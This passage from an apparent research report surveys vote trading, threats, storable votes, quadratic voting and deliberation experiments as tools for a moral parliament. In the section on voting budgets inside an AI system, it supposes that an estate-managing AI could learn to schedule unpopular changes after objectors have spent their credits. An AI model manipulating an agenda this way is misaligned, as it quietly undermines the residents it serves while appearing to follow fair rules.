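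The 2014 LessWrong discussion of the parliament ran into this problem. One participant imagined 100 delegates voting on ten bills in a known order. Another replied that promises would then work in only one direction, and that delegates would start bargaining over the order. Voting on everything at once would avoid that. A third suggestion was to hold only one of the votes, chosen at random.

Both changes ensure that no bloc gains from the order of voting, but neither ensures that blocs keep their promises. In a simultaneous vote, the first bloc is still better off by 1 if it votes against Y, whatever the second bloc does.

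Reputation can partly enforce vote trades among real people. Casella and Macé cite experiments by Fischbacher and Schudy in which people voted on a series of issues and could see one another's votes. Some people supported issues that cost them money, in the hope that the people who gained would return the favor. Early issues passed more often than later ones, as one would expect if people cooperate partly to earn future favors. In theory, patient voters who meet repeatedly can sustain such deals, because anyone who cheats loses support for her own proposals later.

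Bills can also depend on each other. A participant in the LessWrong discussion imagined one bill declaring that cows are people and another forbidding the eating of people. A delegate who likes beef and opposes cannibalism can't decide how to vote on the second until she knows whether the first passed. Casella and Palfrey's proofs assume that bills are independent, since a ballot's value to a voter would otherwise change with every trade. Moral theories often link decisions in this way, so the proofs cover only some of the decisions a moral parliament would face.

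Whoever writes the motions has power too. Casella and Macé describe work by Câmara and Eguia on a chair who can split issues and recombine them. Suppose each of three voters has a pet project that is worth 3 to her and -2 to each of the others. In separate votes, each project fails two to one. But the chair could write a bill with half of the first project and half of the second, which would give each of their supporters a net gain of 0.5, and write similar bills for the other two pairs. Each bill would pass two to one, and together they would enact all three projects, leaving every voter 1 worse off. Bostrom's sketch doesn't specify who proposes motions, and this example shows that the choice matters even when every delegate votes honestly.

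### Threats between delegates

Delegates who can make binding promises can also make binding threats. Suppose ninety delegates want option A and ten want option B, and a lottery weighted by votes will decide. The ninety value A at 1 and B at 0, and the ten value them the other way round. A third option, D, is worse for everyone, at −20 for the ninety and −1 for the ten.

| What the ten do | The 90 expect | The 10 expect |
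|---|---|---|
| Vote for B | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Vote for D | −1.1 | −0.1 |
| Threaten to vote for D, and get B for certain | 0 | 1 |

If the ninety believe the threat, they will vote for B, because 0 is better than −1.1. A tenth of the parliament would then get everything it wants. The ten would hurt themselves by carrying out the threat, so the ninety should believe it only if the ten can commit in advance. The device that makes the ten's commitments credible in a fair trade would also make this threat credible. The as-if lottery doesn't help, because the delegates think D has a real chance.

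One participant in the LessWrong discussion thought the main difficulty was keeping the delegates from negotiating quite like real agents. For example, a delegate might threaten to adopt a terrible policy to gain leverage. The participant worried that clever delegates, especially if a superintelligent AI simulated them, would find strategies nobody had foreseen. One proposed remedy was to give the delegates no intelligence at all.

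Bostrom ruled out blackmail, and the bargaining models suggest a way to make that rule precise. Whoever sets up the parliament can fix in advance what happens if talks fail, for example that every delegate votes for its own favorite option. A delegate can then offer the other side something better than that outcome, but it can't offer to refrain from something worse. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's lottery fixes the outcome of failed talks in this way when it serves as the disagreement point.

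The rule doesn't remove every advantage of being dangerous. If the ten sincerely thought D was the best option, the ninety would still make large concessions to avoid a 10% chance of it, even without a threat. The ninety could avoid this only by barring options like D from the start, which again raises the question of who sets the limits.

When the seats represent people, nobody can stipulate how those people will behave if talks fail. Secret ballots would prevent members from proving that they had carried out a threat, but also from proving that they had kept a bargain. A parliament of real people needs some way to enforce bargains without enforcing threats, such as public agreements that a neutral chair approves before they bind anyone.

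### Trades made before the facts are known

Delegates can also trade votes in one possible situation for votes in another. Total utilitarians care much more about what happens if the universe can support an immense amount of life than if it can support only a limited amount. The computer engineer Wei Dai argued on LessWrong in 2014 that, before anyone knew which kind of universe this was, utilitarian delegates would have traded their votes in the limited kind for more votes in the immense kind.

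In an invented example, someone has equal credence in utilitarianism and egoism and has $100 to spend. She thinks the universe is equally likely to be large or small. A dollar is worth 1 to the egoist delegates in either case, but to the utilitarian delegates it is worth 1,000 if the universe is large and 1 if it is small.

| | Utilitarians get if large | Utilitarians get if small | Utilitarians' expected value | Egoists' expected value |
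|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | $50 | $50 | 25,025 | 50 |
| Trade | $90 | $0 | 45,000 | 55 |

Both sides prefer the trade. If the universe then turns out to be small, she should spend all $100 on herself, even though she is still evenly divided between the two theories. Dai argued that the evidence has moved toward a limited universe, so anyone who once took an immense one seriously might now have a parliament in which the delegates who care about the far future have already traded away their votes.

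One could reply that no such deal took place, since her delegates are imaginary and she didn't consult them when she was still unsure about the universe. But no deal in a moral parliament actually takes place, so anyone who gives this reply needs to explain why she should honor the bargain her delegates would strike today and ignore the one they would have struck last year. She could avoid the problem by convening the parliament only with her present knowledge, but she would then give up trades that would once have been improvements according to every theory. This is the earlier puzzle about joint and separate decisions, applied to possible worlds instead of dinners.

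Her credences may also change. Suppose the egoists have promised $90 in the large universe, and she then reads a book that lowers her credence in egoism to 5%. It isn't clear whether the promise still stands, or whose share the money should come from. A participant in the LessWrong discussion suggested that the delegates would have to bargain over complete plans covering every way her moral views might change, and admitted that this was messy.

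Such trades are familiar among real people and often sensible. Suppose engineers haven't yet surveyed the town's two valleys to find out which would hold a reservoir. The people in both valleys could agree that whichever side keeps its homes will pay to rehouse the other. Each side would probably sign, since either might be flooded. After the survey, the people on the dry side would have no selfish reason to sign, so the agreement would protect the others only if the town had already made it binding.

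## Storable votes and quadratic voting in theory, experiment and use

The valley's residents might also save their homes without making a deal with anyone. Suppose the town gives each of its 100 voters ten votes to divide as they like among the year's ten decisions. If the 30 residents put all their votes against the reservoir, they cast 300. If the other 70 people spread their 700 votes evenly, they cast only 70 for it, and it fails. They can still build it if they want it badly enough to cast more than 300 votes for it, but that leaves them fewer for the other decisions.

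Unlike vote trading, a budget of votes doesn't require anyone to find a partner, rely on a promise or learn what other people want. It can also help a minority that has nothing to trade. In *Minorities and Storable Votes*, Casella, Palfrey and Riezman (2008) describe 100 citizens who vote on three proposals. Fifty-five want all three to pass, and 45 want all three to fail.

| | Value of winning to each of the 55 | Value of winning to each of the 45 |
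|---|---|---|
| Proposal 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Proposal 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Proposal 3 | 1 | 3 |

Under majority rule all three pass. The 55 already win everything, so they have no reason to trade. If the two groups' values are on the same scale, the total value is 330, but it would be 410 if proposal 3 failed. If each citizen instead gets six votes and divides them in proportion to the values in the table, proposal 1 passes by 165 votes to 45, proposal 2 passes by 110 to 90, and proposal 3 fails by 135 to 55.

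If the 55 knew how the 45 were going to vote, they could win all three proposals, because they have 330 votes and need only 273 to cast one more than the 45 on each. The 45 can protect themselves by being unpredictable. If they put all 270 of their votes on one proposal picked at random, the 55 have enough votes to block them on only one of the three, so the 45 win their chosen proposal at least two times in three.

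### Storable votes

The economist Alessandra Casella proposed the idea in a working paper, *Storable Votes* (2002). The example in the published version (2005) is the European Central Bank, whose Governing Council meets regularly to decide whether to change interest rates. In her original model, a member who abstained at one meeting could use the saved vote at a later one. Later versions give everyone one regular vote on each decision and a stock of bonus votes to add wherever they like.

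Members learn how much a proposal matters to them only when it comes up, so they have to weigh using a bonus vote now against saving it for an unknown later proposal. The best strategy is to set thresholds for how much a proposal must matter before casting each additional vote. These thresholds are hard to calculate because they depend on how many votes everyone else has left. Casella expected the scheme to improve on ordinary voting if there are enough voters or decisions, or if opinion is not too polarized.

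When two voters disagree under ordinary voting, they tie and chance decides. Suppose instead that each voter has two bonus votes to use across two proposals, and that each proposal is equally likely to be worth any amount from 1 to 100 to each of them. Each should cast one vote on the first proposal if it is worth less than 50 to her, and three if it is worth more. The voter who cares more will then often win.

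Casella, Gelman and Palfrey (2006), in *An experimental study of storable votes*, tried this with 182 students at two California universities. A computer put them in groups of two, three or six and gave each student a random value, for or against, on each of two or three proposals. Students earned money when a vote went their way. The researchers measured surplus, which is 0% if chance settles every disagreement and 100% if the side with more at stake always wins.

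Compared with one vote per decision, storable votes raised surplus by 38 points in groups of two and by 4 points in groups of six, but lowered it by 3 points in groups of three. Three people can't tie, so ordinary voting already works well for them. Also, everyone casts all their remaining votes on the last proposal, however little they care about it, so one member can have enough votes left to overrule the other two.

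Nearly all the students cast more votes when they had more at stake. That was enough to bring the groups' earnings very close to the theoretical prediction, even though the students didn't calculate the right thresholds and the ones they used varied widely. This result matters more for practical use than the size of the gains, since few voters will ever solve the game.

Those students had no permanent opponents. Casella, Palfrey and Riezman studied the hardest case for a minority, committees in which three students always opposed the other two. Under majority rule, the two would never win. Each committee voted on two proposals, and each student had two bonus votes. In some sessions, each member of a group had a separate random value for each proposal. In others, the members shared the same values, so they agreed about which proposal mattered more.

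| | Members have separate priorities | Members share priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals the minority won | about 15% | 22% to 26% |
| A minority member's earnings, as a share of a majority member's | 16% to 20% | 32% to 44% |
| Change in surplus compared with majority rule | −10 points | +2 points |

The −10 figure also covers a session with groups of five and four, where the minority won about 23% of proposals. A minority with shared priorities can concentrate its votes on the same proposal, so it wins more often, and it tends to win when its winning is better for the committee as a whole. A minority with scattered priorities still gains, but the committee as a whole does worse.

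In this set-up, if both groups coordinate perfectly, a majority more than one and a half times as large as the minority can win both proposals every time, as seventy townspeople could against thirty. The valley's residents won in the opening example only because the town had ten decisions to vote on, so the majority had to spread its votes more thinly.

### Why the price is squared

Under storable votes, the tenth vote on an issue takes as much of a voter's budget as the first, which encourages people to put all their votes on one issue. Under quadratic voting, each additional vote on an issue takes more credits than the last. One vote takes 1 credit, two take 4 in total, three take 9, and v votes take v².

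Quadratic voting squares the cost so that people buy votes in proportion to what they have at stake. Suppose a voter gains u if her side wins, and each vote she buys raises her side's chance of winning by the same small amount, p. Then v votes are worth p × u × v to her. One more vote adds pu to her expected gain and about 2v to her cost, so she stops buying when the two are equal, at v = pu/2. If p is the same for everybody, a person with twice as much at stake buys twice as many votes.

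Other prices don't have this effect. If every vote cost the same, she would buy none or as many as she could afford. If v votes cost v³, she would stop when 3v² = pu, and someone with twice the stake would buy only about 1.4 times as many votes.

Suppose 60 voters each have a stake of 1 in one outcome, and 40 voters each have a stake of 2 in the other. In the table's units, a voter with a stake of 1 buys one vote.

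| Rule | Votes from the 60 | Votes from the 40 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, one vote | 60 | 40 | the 60 |
| v votes cost v³ | 60 | 57 | the 60 |
| v votes cost v² | 60 | 80 | the 40 |

Only the squared price gives vote totals equal to the totals at stake, 60 and 80.

Steven Lalley and Glen Weyl proved this in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (2014) for a large population deciding one yes-or-no question. The voters' values are independent and come from a distribution that everyone knows, and voters spend something they value for its own sake, such as money. If the average value is zero, so that neither side has an expected advantage, votes become almost exactly proportional to values as the population grows. When one side does have an advantage, the voters with the most extreme values may not vote in proportion to them, although Casella and Sanchez (2022), in *Democracy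 and Intensity of Preferences*, report that the decision still becomes efficient.

If people pay in money, a rich person can buy influence more easily than a poor one. Most proposals for public use therefore give everyone the same number of credits, which can be used only for voting on a list of issues. A voter then weighs a vote on one issue against votes on the others instead of against money. Casella and Sanchez show that, if she believes each vote always has the same effect, she should still vote in proportion to her stakes, scaled to fit her budget. With 100 credits and two issues worth 3 and 4 to her, she casts six votes on the first and eight on the second (36 + 64 = 100).

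Casella and Sanchez add that nobody has worked out how fully strategic voters would behave under quadratic voting on several issues. They also note that this belief is generally false, though the error may be too subtle for voters to notice.

The credits also measure less than the money does. Doubling all of a voter's stakes leaves her votes unchanged, so her votes show only how much she cares about each issue relative to the others. That suits a moral parliament, whose members have no common scale. But when there is only one issue, voting with credits gives the same result as majority rule. If each member of the 60 and the 40 has 100 credits, everyone casts ten votes and the 60 win by 600 to 400.

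### Linking many decisions

Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein took the idea of a budget further in 2007. If a group faces many similar decisions and the designer knows how often people feel strongly, the designer can fix how many times each person can claim to feel strongly. For example, if people typically feel strongly about one decision in ten, each person must mark exactly ten out of 100 decisions as important. Exaggerating about one decision uses up a mark she needs for another, so she does best by being honest. Jackson and Sonnenschein proved that the loss from not knowing what people really want shrinks toward zero as the number of decisions grows.

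This rule also limits a theory that treats everything as a catastrophe. Under the absolutist theory that troubled Doug, only ten lies out of 100 could be reported as the worst. The drawback is that the designer must know the distribution in advance. If some people have twenty important decisions, the rule forces them to misreport half of them. Casella and colleagues call their own scheme simple by comparison, because nobody needs to know the distribution to hand out bonus votes, but it is less efficient.

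### Tests on real issues

The laboratory groups voted on values that a computer assigned. To see how the rules would do with real opinions, Casella and Sanchez surveyed 647 Californians in May 2016 about four propositions proposed for the state's November ballot. These concerned bilingual education, reporting undocumented immigrants to federal authorities, teachers' tenure, and public votes on large infrastructure bonds. Each person voted, then divided 100 points among the propositions to show how important each was.

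Half the sample then received one bonus vote to add to a proposition. The other half used a simplified form of quadratic voting, choosing four votes of weight 1, three of weight 1.2, two of weight 1.5, or one of weight 2. These weights are close to what four credits would give under the exact formula.

Neither method changed the result of any proposition. Because this was only one election for each method, Casella and Sanchez drew 10,000 new electorates at random from each sample and counted their votes under several assumptions about how people use them. The averages were as follows.

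| | One bonus vote | Simplified quadratic voting |
|---|---|---|
| Surplus under majority rule in the same sample | 71% | 94% |
| Surplus under the new rule | 85% | 98% |
| Simulated electorates in which a minority won at least once | 35% | 30% |
| Share of those in which total value fell | 11% | 31% |

Majority rule already did well, especially in the quadratic sample, so there was little left to gain, and the differences in average surplus weren't statistically significant. When Casella and Sanchez pooled the two samples, majority rule captured 89% of the surplus, the bonus vote 94% and quadratic voting 97%. In simulations using the votes people actually cast, electorates with a minority win lost total value 28% of the time under the bonus vote and 36% of the time under quadratic voting.

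That is a higher failure rate than an earlier study of survey data suggested. In *Protecting Minorities in Binary Elections*, Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues (2008) estimated that when a minority with especially intense preferences won through a bonus vote, total value rose 85% to 95% of the time. Both estimates rely on people's own reports of how much they care, and the Californians were not rewarded for reporting accurately.

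Researchers have also tested quadratic voting as a survey method, with no collective decision to make. In *Quadratic voting in the wild*, Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned about 3,200 American voters to give their opinions on ten policies with a seven-point scale, with 100 credits, or with both. People using credits took about 30 seconds longer and revised their answers about five times, compared with once on the scale. They also gave fewer extreme answers, partly because someone who spreads 100 credits evenly over ten issues can cast at most three votes on each.

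A better test is whether people's answers predict what they do. In *Who cares?*, Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024) randomly assigned 3,551 Americans to answer on a seven-point scale, on the same scale with a follow-up question about personal importance, or by quadratic voting. They then let respondents donate part of a possible $100 lottery prize to groups on either side of the gun and immigration debates. Four months later, they asked some of them to write to their senators about bills on abortion and the minimum wage.

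Credits predicted donations on both issues better than the plain scale did. They also better predicted the length of letters about abortion, but not of letters about the minimum wage. The extra question about importance reduced this advantage. For example, credits did not predict immigration donations better than it did by a statistically significant margin. Six percent of people dropped out of the quadratic survey, compared with 1% for the other surveys.

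These results suggest that a budget makes people separate their priorities from opinions they merely hold. They don't show that people would answer as honestly if the votes decided something. Cavaillé and colleagues also point out that two people who spend nine credits on an issue may not care about it equally.

Some public bodies have used quadratic voting for real choices. In 2019 the Democratic caucus of the Colorado House of Representatives gave its members 100 tokens each to rank bills competing for limited funding, and an equal-pay bill ranked highest. Taiwan's government has used quadratic voting to let the public choose among projects in its Presidential Hackathon, a contest for ideas to improve public services. Both cases show that people can use the system, but neither had a comparison group, so they provide little evidence about whether it led to better choices. Ranking bills or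 projects is also easier than settling a conflict over values.

### How people could game a budget, or misuse it

The squared price gives voters a reason to collude. Suppose one member of the cooperative cares only about films and another only about dinner, and each has 100 credits. Acting alone, each can cast ten votes on her own issue. If they agree to split their credits evenly between the two issues, each casts about seven votes on films and seven on dinner, so both issues get about 14 votes. A hundred members with a hundred different concerns could raise the votes on each from ten to 100 in the same way. Storable votes don't have this problem, because splitting them between issues doesn't increase the total.

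As with vote trades, a secret ballot makes such agreements hard to enforce. This should deter them among strangers, but may not in a political party or a family, where people trust each other more.

The same arithmetic lets a person gain votes by using two accounts. Splitting 100 credits between them raises the votes that person can cast on one issue from ten to 14, even if the second account brings no new credits. Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source software with a related formula, has had to fight fake accounts for this reason.

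Quadratic voting can therefore violate clone independence in a moral parliament. If utilitarianism has 90 credits, it can cast about 9.5 votes on one issue, but if ten varieties of it have nine credits each, they can cast 30 between them. The solution is to give every theory the same number of credits, whatever its credence, and multiply its votes by its credence afterward. If every theory gets 100 credits, a single utilitarian theory with 90% credence can cast ten votes, which count as nine. Ten varieties with 9% credence each can also cast ten votes apiece, but each variety's ten votes count as 0.9, for the same total of nine.

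Whoever controls the agenda can exhaust a group's votes by reintroducing the same motion. Suppose the town's council puts the reservoir to a vote at all ten of the year's meetings. If the other 70 voters cast 70 votes each time, the valley's 30 residents need 71 votes to stop it, so their 300 votes last only four meetings. The motion passes at the fifth, and the town floods the valley. A rule against reintroducing a defeated motion would prevent this, and so would returning the votes used to defeat it.

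Even the order of agenda items can matter. *Agenda control as a cheap talk game* (Casella 2011) studies committees whose members each have a single bonus vote. It treats the choice of order as "cheap talk," the economists' term for a message that doesn't directly affect anyone's payoff. By scheduling an item early, a chair may signal to the others that they care about it.

People also use their votes badly. In the quadratic half of the California survey, 40% chose the single heavy vote, though only 24% should have, given the importance they had reported. Mistakes hurt some voters more than others. In the experiment with permanent minorities, a minority member who always split her bonus votes evenly could expect to lose 15% of her earnings if her group's members had separate priorities, and 50% if they shared the same ones. The corresponding losses for majority members were 4% and 8%. The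 minority students split their votes less often than the majority students did, perhaps because they had more to lose.

The students avoided a worse outcome, in which everyone spreads their bonus votes evenly and the result is majority rule again. A single minority member usually can't change that result by voting differently, so a minority needs some way to agree on where to concentrate its votes. That is hard to allow without also allowing collusion.

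Finally, some people have more at stake in public decisions than others. Suppose 25 of the town's decisions affect whether a wheelchair user can get around, and her neighbor cares about only one of them. With 100 credits each under quadratic voting, she can cast two votes on each of the 25, and he can cast ten on his one. With 100 storable votes each, she could cast four on each of the 25, and he could cast all 100 on his one.

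A defender can say that both have had the same total influence and that nobody is entitled to more. If the 25 decisions were about parks, that would be reasonable. When they are about basic access, most people would think she shouldn't have to spend votes on it at all, and the town should take those questions off the ballot. A vote budget works best among people who have equally important interests at stake.

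### Voting budgets inside an AI system

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman built small artificial agents that choose actions by a vote among moral theories. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Here, each moral theory has its own reward and its own voting budget, and learns how to spend that budget. At every step, each theory votes for or against the available actions, the system multiplies those votes by the theory's credence, and the agent takes the action with the highest total.

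The agents faced versions of the trolley problem on a simple grid. A runaway trolley will hit some people unless the agent diverts it toward one bystander. Utilitarianism favors diverting it if that reduces the number of people harmed, while a rule-based theory opposes causing harm. With only one dilemma to vote on, each theory cast all its votes, so the theory with the higher credence won however many people were on the track. When the agent faced two dilemmas in a row and the stakes of the second weren't known in advance, the theories saved votes if little was at stake in the first.

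In another version, the agent could push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it toward two people, or do nothing. Pushing him was best under utilitarianism and doing nothing was best under the rule-based theory, but diverting the trolley was a tolerable compromise under both. The agents almost never diverted it, because the theory with slightly more credence could always secure its top-ranked option. They occasionally chose the compromise when the theories were trained without information about which opponent they faced.

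A vote budget helps a minority win some decisions, but it doesn't produce compromises within a single decision as bargaining can. Ecoffet and Lehman found that training was less stable when votes had a quadratic cost, and they used a linear cost for their main results.

Under their alternative, variance voting, the agent follows MEC with the theories' scores normalized to equal variance, rather than letting the theories choose their votes. This did find the compromise. But adding a disastrous option that neither theory would ever choose could change the agent's decision, much as the migraine research changed Abdullah's.

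The later proportional methods of Chandak and colleagues and of Kim and colleagues don't use spending strategies either. Both avoid the instability that arises when theories compete, but neither takes into account how much a particular decision matters to anyone.

A budget might supply that information to an AI system that serves many people. Suppose a system manages a housing estate for 1,000 residents, makes 1,000 decisions a year, and gives each resident 1,000 storable votes. If the others spread their votes evenly, one resident can put all of hers on a single decision and beat them by 1,000 votes to 999. With 1,000 credits under quadratic voting, she could cast only about 32 votes, and 31 residents would have to act together to win, by 980 votes to 969. The quadratic rule is therefore an important protection for a system with thousands of decisions, even though it also rewards collusion.

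Residents would not cast 1,000 votes a year themselves, but the system could estimate what each one wants and vote for them, as Ecoffet and Lehman's did for moral theories. If the estimates were perfect, the system would not need a budget to keep people honest, and rescaling everyone's scores would be enough. But it would have to learn what people want from what they tell it, and a resident who complained furiously about everything would soon appear to have strong feelings about everything. Deducting credits for complaints would discourage that.

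Alternatively, each resident could divide 100 credits among a few subjects, such as heating, noise and repairs, and the system could apply those weights all year. This would take residents little effort, but someone would have to choose the subjects, and a resident with problems in several subjects would have less influence on each.

The budget would also need an end date. If credits expired each December, people would use up their remaining credits on things they hardly cared about, as the students did on their last proposal. If credits never expired, long-standing residents could outvote newcomers with years of savings. A small daily allowance with a cap on savings would reduce both problems, but it would limit how much a small group could save for the decision it cared about most.

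The system's control over the agenda would be harder to deal with. Ecoffet and Lehman suggested, but didn't test, that a theory might learn to create high-stakes situations for its rivals so that they would use up their budgets. A system managing the estate could do something similar even if no theory had learned to. If it learned that decisions went through more smoothly when objectors had few credits left, it could schedule an unpopular change for the week after a fight about parking. Every vote would still be fair by the rules, so the residents would also need a say in when votes were held.

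## Experiments on compromise and deliberation among people

A voting budget takes people's wants as given and lets them show how strong those wants are. People who share a decision can also try to change what the others want. In the cooperative, a member who cares about clams could try to convince the thirty who like linguine that clams suffer, and if she succeeded, they would no longer want linguine. She could instead offer them her vote on the film program if they vote for curry, but they would still prefer linguine.

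### Arguing and bargaining

The social theorist Jon Elster drew this distinction in his work on the assemblies that wrote the American and French constitutions. Bargainers rely on promises and threats, while arguers rely on reasons. List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, quote his description of an ambitious hope for argument, that "a rational discussion would tend to produce unanimous preferences." Unanimity would make a voting rule unnecessary, but they think it is unattainable in a group of any size.

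Most advocates of deliberative democracy claim only that a vote alone is not enough and that the people affected should first discuss the decision as informed equals, as List (2017) explains in *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*. James Fishkin, who directs Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, adds the empirical claim that deliberation can reduce polarization and improve public judgment in *Trust in the Demos Isn't Naive — It's Empirical* (2025).

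Critics expect discussion to push people further apart. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, summarize the best-known version of this argument, Cass Sunstein's "law of group polarization." It holds that a group that leans one way moves further that way, because its members hear more arguments for that side, compare themselves with one another and shift to fit in. Other research suggests that partisans look for flaws in opposing arguments but accept arguments for their own side uncritically, so even a balanced discussion could harden their views.

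Bostrom's proposal is a form of bargaining, in which delegates trade support on issues without changing their moral views. Newberry and Ord's delegates try to persuade one another, but each represents a fixed moral theory, so persuasion can change only how the delegate votes. In the one-person case, the arguments that change Kira's credences happen outside the parliament.

A parliament of people can't neatly separate compromise from deliberation, because its members hear the arguments themselves. Its designer has to decide whether to let them talk first, and whether to count the opinions they held before or after the discussion.

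### Which compromise people prefer

If delegates only bargain, someone still has to judge which bargain is best. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested whether ordinary people judge compromises by adding each side's gains or multiplying them, as the weighted Nash solution does.

They asked American adults recruited online to imagine that a health department wanted feedback on three proposals. Each proposal would help three groups of 33 people by different amounts, for example by cutting the cost of a medical visit. Participants picked "the best compromise." In one scenario, the two leading proposals were:

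| | First group saves | Second group saves | Third group saves | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal proposal | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Equal proposal | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

Some participants saw only the numbers, and others also saw charts. In one chart, the proposal with the highest sum covered the largest area. In the other, the proposal with the highest product was the box with the largest volume. The next table shows what people chose when the two rules disagreed, with 216 answers in each row.

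| Participants saw | Chose the largest product | Chose the largest sum | Chose the remaining proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 54% | 17% | 29% |
| Area chart | 76% | 12% | 12% |
| Volume chart | 67% | 18% | 15% |
| Both charts | 73% | 11% | 16% |

The product won easily in every version, including the one whose chart favored the sum. But the numbers alone seem to have confused many people. When both rules favored the same proposal, only 42% of those without charts chose it, compared with the third expected from guessing.

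The main set of scenarios was also narrow. Every gain was 1, 51 or 101, and the groups were the same size. Apart from ties, the two rules can therefore disagree only when one proposal gives 101 to two groups and 1 to the third while another gives 51 to all three. Someone who disliked leaving a group out would also choose the equal proposal, without thinking about products.

Moore and colleagues partly addressed this by running a second set with gains drawn at random from 1 to 101, which showed the same trend. They also compared the product with a rule based only on the worst-off group's result, and with a sum that subtracts a penalty for inequality. People favored the product over both, whatever the size of the penalty. Earlier experiments they cite found that people prefer a larger total to the best result for the worst-off. The product lies between those two extremes, so the findings are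 fairly consistent.

These results support bargained compromise in general better than they support the weighted formula. Because the groups were equal in size, participants didn't have to judge whether a group of 60 should count for more than a group of 40. The participants were also onlookers, and a member of the second group, who would save $101 under one proposal and $51 under the other, might have valued equality less.

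The two rules disagreed in 17% of the random scenarios, but they may disagree less often elsewhere. When Moore and colleagues applied both to existing data, the rules disagreed in only 89 of 12,600 cases (0.7%) from the Moral Machine survey and 1,521 of 98,694 (1.5%) from a collection of everyday moral dilemmas.

### Agreeing on what the disagreement is about

Discussion could help a parliament without producing agreement if it made members' preferences single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked when the options can be placed on one line so that each person likes options less the further they are from her favorite in either direction. Majority preferences then can't form a cycle, and the middle voter's favorite beats every other option in a head-to-head vote.

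The cooperative's dinner comes close to this. If the dishes are ordered pie, linguine, curry, and the ten members who care about all animals would rather eat clams than pork, every member's ranking fits the line. Linguine beats pie by 60 votes to 40 and curry by 70 to 10, with twenty members indifferent between linguine and curry. The members don't need the same reasons for their rankings. The twenty who think pork is forbidden may not see dinner as a question about animal suffering, but their preferences still fit.

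List and colleagues examined whether discussion moves real preferences toward a pattern like this. They used nine deliberative polls. Fishkin and others have run such polls in many countries. Organizers interview a random sample of the public, send them balanced briefing papers, and bring them together for a weekend. Participants talk in small moderated groups, question competing experts, and answer the original questions again at the end.

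The polls covered thirteen issues on which people ranked at least three options. For each issue, the researchers found the line that fitted the most people's rankings and recorded the share of people it fitted. In the three-way cycle from the beginning of this report, that share is two thirds, the lowest possible with three options. Across all the issues, the share rose by an average of 10 percentage points after the weekend.

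| Issues | Change, all participants | Change, better-informed half | Change, less-informed half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with little prior public attention | +14 | +21 | +13 |
| Three with moderate attention | +12 | +13 | +10 |
| Three with a lot of attention | −1 | +8 | −11 |

The two halves are divided by score on a quiz at the end of the weekend, and their columns cover ten of the thirteen issues. On all ten, the increase was larger among people who scored well. That counts against the possibility that participants simply copied the positions of politicians they liked.

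Agreement on a first choice rose on only four of the thirteen issues and fell slightly on average. But the option that beat all others in head-to-head votes changed on eight issues, so a parliament that voted on Sunday would often have decided differently from one that voted on Friday.

The gains came on questions such as how Texas utilities should generate electricity, which made up nine of the thirteen issues. Discussion produced no overall gain on the three issues that had already received a lot of attention, which were the British monarchy, whether Australia should become a republic, and a local airport in New Haven. Conflicts between moral outlooks seem more like these three, because people have usually argued about them for years. But the better-informed half of participants did improve even on these issues, so discussion might still help a moral parliament whose members study the question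 first.

People with different values may also be hard to fit onto one line. The cooperative's members might fit on one line for dinner and another for the rent, but a single decision that involved both could need two lines, and cycles could then return.

### A weekend in Dallas

*America in One Room*, a national experiment in September 2019, tested whether discussion brings opponents closer. It gathered 526 registered voters in a Dallas hotel for a weekend, and 523 of them completed it. They discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in groups of about 13. A control group of 844 people answered the same questions at home. Everyone rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favor).

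Fishkin and colleagues judged Democrats and Republicans to be extremely polarized at the start on 26 of the proposals. The two parties ended up closer on 22 of these, and the narrowing was statistically significant on 18. The table shows average ratings on five.

| Proposal | Democrats before | Democrats after | Republicans before | Republicans after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make undocumented immigrants leave before applying to return | 3.3 | 2.4 | 7.9 | 5.3 |
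| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 | 8.3 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Give each newborn a government bond | 6.8 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific trade agreement | 7.2 | 8.6 | 4.2 | 6.2 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 | 7.9 | 3.5 | 3.0 |

On all five of these proposals, both parties moved in the same direction, whereas bargainers would normally meet somewhere between their starting points. Where the gap narrowed, it was because one party moved further than the other. Republicans moved a long way on immigration and Democrats on the minimum wage, but these shifts were not a trade, because neither side had offered the other anything.

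The participants also felt warmer toward their opponents. Democrats' average rating of Republicans on a "feeling thermometer" rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35, while the control group's ratings hardly changed. The people with the strongest opinions changed them most. Some of that change would have happened anyway, because someone who starts at 0 or 10 can only move toward the middle, but it was significantly larger than the change among similar people in the control group.

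This is good evidence that discussion between opponents need not polarize them. It is weaker evidence against Sunstein's account, because the organizers removed the causes of polarization he identifies. Experts and briefing papers supplied both sides' arguments, trained moderators did not share their own views, and participants recorded their opinions in confidence, so nobody had to defy a group in public.

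Most of the change in opinion did not last. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) combined the 26 polarized proposals into a single score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The participants' average was 4.14 before the weekend, 3.87 just after it and 4.05 ten months later. There was no lasting effect compared with the control group. The warmer feelings also faded considerably.

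But a year after the event, 59.5% of participants intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3% for Donald Trump, compared with 44.6% and 40.8% of the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the difference to a "civic awakening." Participants followed the campaign more closely, knew more about politics and had more confidence that their opinions were worth hearing.

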